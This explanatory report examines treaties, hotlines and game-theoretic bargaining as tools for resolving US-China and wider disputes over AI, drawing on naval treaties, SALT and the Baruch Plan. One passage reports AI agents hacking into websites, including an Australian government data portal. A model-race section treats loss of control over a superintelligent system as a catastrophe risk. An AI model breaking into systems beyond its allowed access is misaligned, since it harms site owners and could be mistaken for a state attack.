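# Treaties and diplomacy as the main tools for resolving conflicts between states over AI

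## The conflicts between states over AI, and the tools of diplomacy

Diplomacy is how states manage their relations through negotiation. Its most formal product is the treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments have used treaties to cap the size of battle fleets, ban chemical weapons and phase out the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Some now want to use them for artificial intelligence (AI), but their efforts have so far had modest results.

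The disputes mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models on very large clusters of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so governments argue about who may buy the chips.

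AI chips and models are dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same processor can help develop a cancer drug or run a targeting system. This complicates arms control, in which rivals agree to limit the kinds, numbers or uses of weapons. A limit on AI chips would affect hospitals and software firms as well as armies, whereas battleships have no civilian customers.

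### What states dispute

The widest dispute is over who leads in AI. President Donald Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas in September 2026 that China can "never get ahead" of the United States (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

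That lead depends partly on chips. The United States limits China's access to the best ones through export controls (national rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad), though it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processor, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Ministry of Commerce calls American policy "technological hegemony" and the pursuit of a monopoly over computing power, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run Global Times.

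A developer short of chips can save some of the work through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, published by NDTV, draws on Reuters reporters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal. It weakens the chip controls by letting a Chinese team pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times, though it cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

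The US government treats the practice as an attack. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese government called the accusation a smear.

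Military use divides the same two governments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries can. He also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. (Other states debate the matter too, in long-running talks on autonomous weapons.)

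Conflicts can also arise from accidents and intrusions that cross borders. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including a data portal run by the government of Australia, an American ally. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure instead. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

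### Who wants what

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI while avoiding a disaster. In a November 2026 speech, Bessent said that the United States and China will keep competing and need to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" or SI, while most other people use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so American documents are easy to misread.

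China wants access to chips and freedom for its companies to develop and sell. Its foreign ministry speaks of open development that benefits all, language that suits a country subject to export controls. On safety, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

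The European Union, by contrast, hopes its AI Act will become an international standard, as its data-protection regulation did, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the developers of powerful models.

Other states matter because of their place in the supply chain. In November 2026 nine of them, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories committed to working together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protecting the ports, energy and networks the industry relies on. When reporters asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

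### Three kinds of dispute

These quarrels differ in structure, and the differences affect what an agreement has to contain.

In some conflicts over AI, one state's gain is the other's loss. Advanced chips are the clearest example. If the United States licenses a large shipment to China, Chinese developers gain computing power and the American lead shrinks. Neither government will yield on this without getting something in return, so an agreement has to be an exchange. China could offer tariff cuts and purchases of American farm goods, both of which the two governments have discussed at their summits. The agreement would need to specify quantities and dates, since a state that has already received what it was promised has less reason to deliver what it owes.

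In other disputes, all the parties would be better off with a common rule, though each wants that rule to be its own. The labelling of AI-generated video is an example. The AI Act requires a watermark that machines can read, and a company that sells in Europe, China and America would rather build one watermark than three. The hard bargaining comes before the agreement. Afterwards, an honest firm would mostly hurt itself by dropping the common format, though a propagandist might not. Such an agreement needs a precise technical text and a way to update it, but few inspectors. It may not need a treaty if one market is large enough that companies adopt its rule everywhere.

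The remaining kind of conflict is over how to avoid a shared danger, an outcome that would hurt every party. For example, an AI agent might stray into another country's power grid, and the victim might mistake this for the start of a war. When the danger comes from a lack of information, both sides have reason to talk, and a reliable channel of communication may be enough. When avoiding the danger requires a sacrifice, such as slower development or a less capable army, each government would like the other to make it while it quietly carries on. An agreement then needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other keeps its word. Most of the difficult history of arms control concerns this situation.

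Real disputes often mix these kinds of conflict, and governments may disagree about which kind they are in. When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, they warned that some of it could be theft of intellectual property, which would make it a conflict over a prize. NDTV reported that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. That sounds like a disagreement about a rule, and the two governments could perhaps write one. But such a rule seems unlikely to hold on its own, because a Chinese developer that ignored it would still gain ground on its American rivals. Military AI also mixes the kinds, since a war started by machine error is a shared danger, but the speed that makes the error more likely is also a military advantage.

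### From dialogue to treaty

States can make several kinds of agreements over AI, which differ in how firmly they bind. The weakest is an agreement to hold a dialogue, a series of meetings in which governments exchange views without promising anything about their conduct. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold one on AI, and Bessent expected them to use it to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

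A hotline, a standing channel for urgent messages, goes a step further, but it works only if both sides have agreed beforehand who answers and what warrants a call. The same September meeting produced an agreement to set one up for AI incidents. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that its value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" (he suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash) and on who staffs each end. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA.

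The next tool is the political commitment, a public promise between governments that has no legal force. Some of these commitments are barely documented. Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks contained the promise. The San Francisco Declaration is a written document, and is most naturally read as a political commitment.

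Treaties rank highest among the tools of diplomacy. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment created no binding obligations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Members of the United Nations must also register their treaties with its secretariat, and no state can invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body.

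A diplomatic tool's legal strength does not determine its usefulness. A working hotline could stop a misunderstanding the same day, which a binding treaty on another subject could not do.

### The life of a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and ending treaties. Negotiators begin by adopting a text. Every state that took part in drafting must consent to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums instead work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects.

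States usually sign the treaty next. For routine business, signing may be enough to bind a state. For more important treaties, signing shows only that the state intends to continue, and the state binds itself later by ratifying. The time in between lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. An AI treaty would depend heavily on those laws, because treaties bind states, not the companies that build the models. A government whose laws do not cover its own developers cannot keep its promises, and it may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking them.

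Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. States that did not sign can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, which exempts it from particular clauses, unless the treaty forbids this or the exemption would undercut the treaty's purpose.

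The treaty then enters into force when it meets its own conditions, usually a fixed number of ratifications, and the time this takes varies. In July 2025, Britain and Germany signed a friendship treaty that covers AI, defence, space and many other subjects. Their leaders exchanged ratifications in Berlin and it took effect on 8 October 2026, as the Azerbaijani agency Report reported in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

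The other case is the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign it, on 5 September 2024. According to LexBlog, it takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Two years after the signing, only the EU, which is not a member state of the Council, had deposited a ratification, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the Hungarian outlet follows, calls the result "expressive hard law" because governments gain the reputation of backing a binding treaty before its institutions have started work. Even in force, the convention would not address most of the disputes above. Hoxtell (2025),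 in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

A treaty in force binds its parties to carry it out in good faith, but it creates no duties for other states without their consent. If the United States and China agreed to stop building certain AI systems, their treaty would leave every other country free to build them.

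The ability to amend a treaty matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a limit on training compute may mean little once developers can get the same capability from less compute. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, so the old and new versions can both be in force at once. Environmental negotiators have eased this problem by agreeing on general aims in a framework convention and leaving specific duties to later protocols. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances was adopted under a 1985 convention.

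A state may withdraw from a treaty under its exit clause or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw without that consent only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice, which is a long time in AI development.

### What would have to be true

Few observers expect an AI treaty between the main rivals soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty on AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. He was speaking of the politics of late 2026, which could change after a bad enough accident or a change of government. More generally, any of these tools constrains competition over AI only if it leads a government to build, sell or deploy something different from what it would have chosen alone. Whether that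 happens depends on six parts of an agreement: the bargain that makes it worth having, the limits it sets, how compliance is checked, the response to violations, the membership, and the rules under which states negotiate it.

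## When an agreement leaves both rivals better off

A government will accept limits on its AI only if it expects to do better under an agreement than by competing. Competition between powerful states is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so both sides could nearly always gain by avoiding it. Rivals still often fail to secure that gain, and the best-known explanation comes from the study of war.

### Why rivals miss good bargains

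War destroys things whoever wins, so two states that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it in advance. Yet wars keep happening. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two players who have to divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20), and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to war.

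Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB. Both prefer peace to war if A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. The costlier the war, the wider this range. The same reasoning applies to an arms race. If two governments would end up roughly level after years of racing to build better AI, they could in principle agree to stay level now and avoid the expense and risk of the race.

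Private information is one obstacle. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they gain by exaggerating. If each side feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Most Russian leaders underrated Japan's forces, but the Japanese could not simply announce how good those forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. A developer with a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, since a convincing demonstration might help a rival copy it. (Inspections run into the same difficulty, the transparency–security trade-off: checking thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets.)

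The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it. This happens when one side is growing stronger. In a ten-year version of the $100 example, two equally strong states share $100 every year. A war in the first year would cost each of them $20 and give the winner all ten years' money. With an even chance of winning, each state can expect $480 from war and $500 from an even split every year, so both should prefer peace.

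Now suppose that after the first year state A will be strong enough to win a war nine times out of ten. State B could then expect only $70 from fighting over the remaining nine years (a tenth of $900, minus $20), so A would have no reason to offer more. Even if A gives B all of the first year's $100, B can expect only $170 in total, which is less than it can expect from attacking at once.

A's leaders may sincerely intend to keep sharing evenly, but B has to consider what they or their successors will do once they no longer need to. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. German leaders in 1914 ran a serious risk of war partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia could have promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger, but the promise would have had little value because nobody could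 have enforced it.

Some stakes also look impossible to divide, and people describe the AI race this way when they call it winner-takes-all. Fearon doubts that this alone explains many wars, because states can pay each other or trade concessions across issues. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. That seems right for AI, because the winner of a race could share what it won, but the loser could not force it to.

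### How AI could shift power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A small early lead in building them could grow into a much larger one. If only one country had such systems, it might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyber-attacks or run very effective influence campaigns abroad. Some writers expect that country to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

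Patell and Guest are far from sure this is possible, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. But a rival only has to believe the shift is coming to have a motive to strike early, through war or sabotage.

A state's promise of good behaviour would be hard to believe, because a penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation or a forfeited sum of money, may seem trivial once AI has made the state far richer and stronger. Its intentions can also change, because governments change and power may tempt people who never expected to have it. Uncertainty makes the problem easier, since a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up, may need only modest reassurance to hold back from war.

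The problem gets worse when what is being bargained over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Trading advanced chips for Chinese promises would pose a similar problem, because the chips would strengthen China and make it harder for Washington to enforce those promises later.

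Fearon finds a partial remedy in older diplomacy, where a state gaining power sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack. A state leading in AI that agreed to slow down would be making a similar concession.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and two of their games come up constantly in arguments about AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. In a trust game, or stag hunt, a player wants to cooperate if the other will cooperate and to defect if the other will defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, because neither player gains by switching alone. (Game theorists call a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium.)

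In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would comply, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing violations. In a trust game, it may be enough to reassure each government that the other will comply.

When people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can often cooperate by punishing a cheat in the next round. Fearon warns that this fails when a single betrayal may be final. He compares states in this position to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim cannot retaliate. A race to superintelligence would pose a similar problem if the winner's lead were decisive.

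### A worked example

The game that two AI rivals are playing depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Suppose that two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, leaves both with −C. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5.

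If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5. Racing brings victory 85% of the time and catastrophe 15% of the time, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing pays only if

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, which means C < 0.35 / 0.15 ≈ 2.33.

If the rival races, pausing gives up the prize and leaves the 15% risk in place, so it is worth −0.15C. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and each then has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2775. Joining the race is therefore worth 0.36125 − 0.2775C, and it pays only if

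0.36125 − 0.2775C > −0.15C, which means C < 0.36125 / 0.1275 ≈ 2.83.

The threshold is higher against a rival that is already racing, mainly because that rival creates part of the danger whatever the other state does. Joining a race adds 12.75 percentage points of risk, while starting one adds 15.

| What a state does | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 2.5 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
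| Races while its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pauses while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

When C is below 2.33, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to race whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a trust game. Above 2.83, each does better to pause whatever the other does, so they hardly need an agreement.

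These numbers are demanding, since a C of 2.33 means that catastrophe is more than twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that thought defeat just as bad as catastrophe would have a C of zero, and it would race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if they hold back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, they accept the 10% risk.

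The thresholds also depend on the assumed risk. If each racer added only a 5% chance of catastrophe, the thresholds would be 9 and 9.5. If each added 30%, they would be about 0.67 and 1.17. The band in which the states play a trust game is always half a unit wide in this example, so two real governments would need some luck to fall within it.

Inside that band, whether a government should pause depends on how confident it is that its rival is pausing. At C = 2.4 it should pause only if it is at least 85% sure, whereas at C = 2.7 about 24% is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that checks on compliance need not be perfect when both sides badly want to avoid a race.

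### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint released in May 2026 without peer review. They trace the approach to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competitors may skimp on safety to get ahead, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse.

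In the newer model, a state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Racing makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. The choice depends on four variables. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is again the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. σ is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

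Depending on these values, the two states are in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that both pause without a promise from the other. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust, they play the trust game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

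States that are nearly level have more reason to race because a little extra speed can decide who wins. A state far ahead has room to be careful, but one barely ahead may lose its lead if it pauses. In the paper's formulas, the incentive to race is strongest slightly away from exact parity, where the laggard has more to gain from taking fewer precautions and can still catch the frontrunner.

The thresholds differ from those in the worked example because only the winner's safety affects the risk. Once one state is racing, another that joins adds little danger and greatly improves its own chances of winning. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Between these values, the states would be in a trust game, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2 because neither side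 can be sure that a sprint would win. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain.

The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of researchers. The median forecast for the chance of human extinction was often around 5% in these surveys, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. These forecasts are opinions, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against.

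The model is also limited to two players, and the authors expect, following Armstrong and his co-authors, that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. They treat each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, whereas presidents face elections and races last for years. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The affiliation is a reason to look closely at the model's inputs, though it does not make the algebra wrong.

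Katzke and Futerman reach the trust game through a different argument. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its own developer if the developer lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. A rational government would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected its rival to do so. This is a good reply to anyone who holds all of those assumptions, though many officials probably want a lead in AI for more ordinary reasons. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows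 for some of these reasons. Roussel and colleagues credit the paper with combining both games in one model that includes the returns states earn on the way to AGI.

Fearon gives a reason to doubt that the trust game fully describes the problem. Two states that faced only a coordination problem should be able to solve it by talking. If Washington and Beijing have not solved it, one of them may prefer to race, or neither may know how the other sees the danger. Public statements are of limited help because a government that cares little about catastrophe still gains by sounding worried if this persuades its rival to pause, while one that is truly afraid may hide its fear to get better terms. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) describes this incentive to hide concern in nuclear diplomacy, where officials who seem too eager for a deal invite demands for concessions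 elsewhere.

### Whether leaders see the danger

No model can determine the value of C. The obvious objection is that the people in charge do not think a catastrophe likely or terrible enough to justify a pause, or that they consider a lead worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to plans by Alibaba's chief executive to invest over $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. In the worked example, this argument against pausing alone is correct for any C below 2.83, but it is not an argument against a mutual pause.

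Weisiger sees the same lack of concern about nuclear weapons, where leaders of the major powers have not considered the failure to reach agreements harmful enough to worry about. During the Cold War, leaders took the danger seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and he finds nothing remotely comparable since.

Models of the AI race depend on what leaders believe, and those beliefs can change. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. As evidence that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government AI safety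 institutes that followed.

More recent polls have had similar results. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author used an AI agent to find the figures.

This shows that worry has spread, but not that leaders will accept limits. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and President Trump opposes global regulation of AI. A serious accident might change minds, but Weisiger doubts that past false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. One of these was Able Archer, a 1983 military exercise that raised fears of a real attack. A frightening AI accident could also lead one government to slow down and another to hurry.

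### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer was based on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium from which bombs are made). According to a history by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the report favoured strict control of raw materials over inspections and policing.

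Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, adopted most of the scheme and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His main change concerned enforcement, which the report had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *International Control*, Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

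The order of the steps mattered as much as the terms. The United States would reduce its arsenal in defined stages as international control took hold. It would guarantee the elimination of its entire stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with his own proposal. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons abolished before any international authority was set up, and it insisted on keeping its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets held that fair negotiation was impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a device for preserving that monopoly.

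Both sequences contained a commitment problem. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb while the Americans still had bombs, and then to trust them to finish disarming. The Soviet sequence required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. In November Stalin made a small concession on inspection by approving a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would be within the Security Council system, where the veto applied.

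At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted to approve its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from being adopted.

Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center article based on Stalin's files, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that his close attention to the talks does not prove he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. By that account, mistrust and ambition are hard to separate, because each government's refusal gave the other a reason to refuse.

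Smaller steps would at least have required less trust. Fearon notes that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only when even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance sharply. Atomic bombs came close to meeting that condition in 1946, because a state with a few was far stronger than a state with none. Computing power can be divided into much smaller units, so two governments could trade limits on it a little at a time, provided that a modest increase in computing did not suddenly make AI much more capable.

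## Deciding what to limit

A treaty can't limit danger directly, so it has to limit something countable that stands in for it, such as warship tonnage or the number of missile silos. The substitute is never perfect, and rivals that still want an advantage spend their money on whatever the treaty doesn't limit. Naval powers did this extensively under the treaties of 1922 to 1936.

### Battleships and cruisers

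After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three countries scrap many of them, and he named the ships. France and Italy joined the treaty that followed in February 1922.

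The treaty measured fleets in tons. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. The negotiators also had to define how to weigh a ship. They used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel.

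Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would settle for less, so it could not bluff. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which left a smaller Japanese fleet strong in its own waters.

The powers scrapped dozens of ships, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes in citing the treaty as a precedent for its own draft. But the treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of smaller warships. Each ship only had to stay within 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Few cruisers of the time were that large, yet admirals treated the ceiling as a standard, and all five navies began building cruisers up to those limits.

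A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. Britain wanted many light cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States, which had fewer bases, wanted large cruisers with a long range. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy did not accept them. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and defined a heavy cruiser as one with guns above 6.1 inches.

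Japan then built the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted as light cruisers. Its designers had left room for eight-inch guns, and the navy fitted them in 1939–40. The London treaty also exempted most surface ships under 600 tons, so Japan crammed heavy weapons into small torpedo boats. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934, weeks after entering service.

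Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference after the others refused it equality. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. An escalator clause let them build bigger ships if a state outside the treaty did, and they used it in 1938. By then Japan was building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

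The Washington treaty stopped the battleship race for about 15 years, as intended, but it also pushed navies towards other ships. The Americans finished two half-built battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and carriers turned out to matter more than battleships in the Pacific war.

### Launchers and warheads

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union decided what to count based mainly on what they could see. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The SALT I interim agreement of May 1972 therefore froze launchers for five years. The Americans kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviets about 1,600, and separate ceilings applied to launch tubes on submarines.

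The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target in 1970. By 1975 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads, without breaking the freeze. The Soviet Union followed, and some of its largest missiles carried up to ten warheads.

Both governments had foreseen this. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on multiple warheads that depended on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow refused. The Soviets proposed banning production but allowing tests, and nobody could have verified the production ban. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would mean.

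SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with the problem through a counting rule. Once a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Flight tests are visible from outside a country, so neither side had to look inside the other's missiles to apply the rule. The treaty never entered into force, but later negotiators used similar rules.

### Where AI falls

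Warships and missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian equipment. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied arms control for technologies where the difference is less clear. They point out that every modern arms control deal has covered something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations fail.

One consideration in deciding what to limit is how easily an outsider can distinguish a military version of the technology from a civilian one. In the 1970s, for example, space rockets stood on open launch pads while military missiles sat in isolated underground silos. When the two versions look alike, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

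The other question is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Ships have many more uses than long-range rockets, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other naval and commercial vessels. Deep integration therefore makes inspections more dangerous to the host state.

| Military and civilian versions | Integration | Main obstacle | Examples |
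|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Little from the technology itself | Long-range ballistic missiles |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Detecting violations, though states can accept close inspection | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Inspections expose other secrets, so states watch from a distance | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Both at once | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

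Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every one in that row. They classified the technologies themselves and set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, so their result points to an obstacle to agreement but doesn't show that agreement is impossible.

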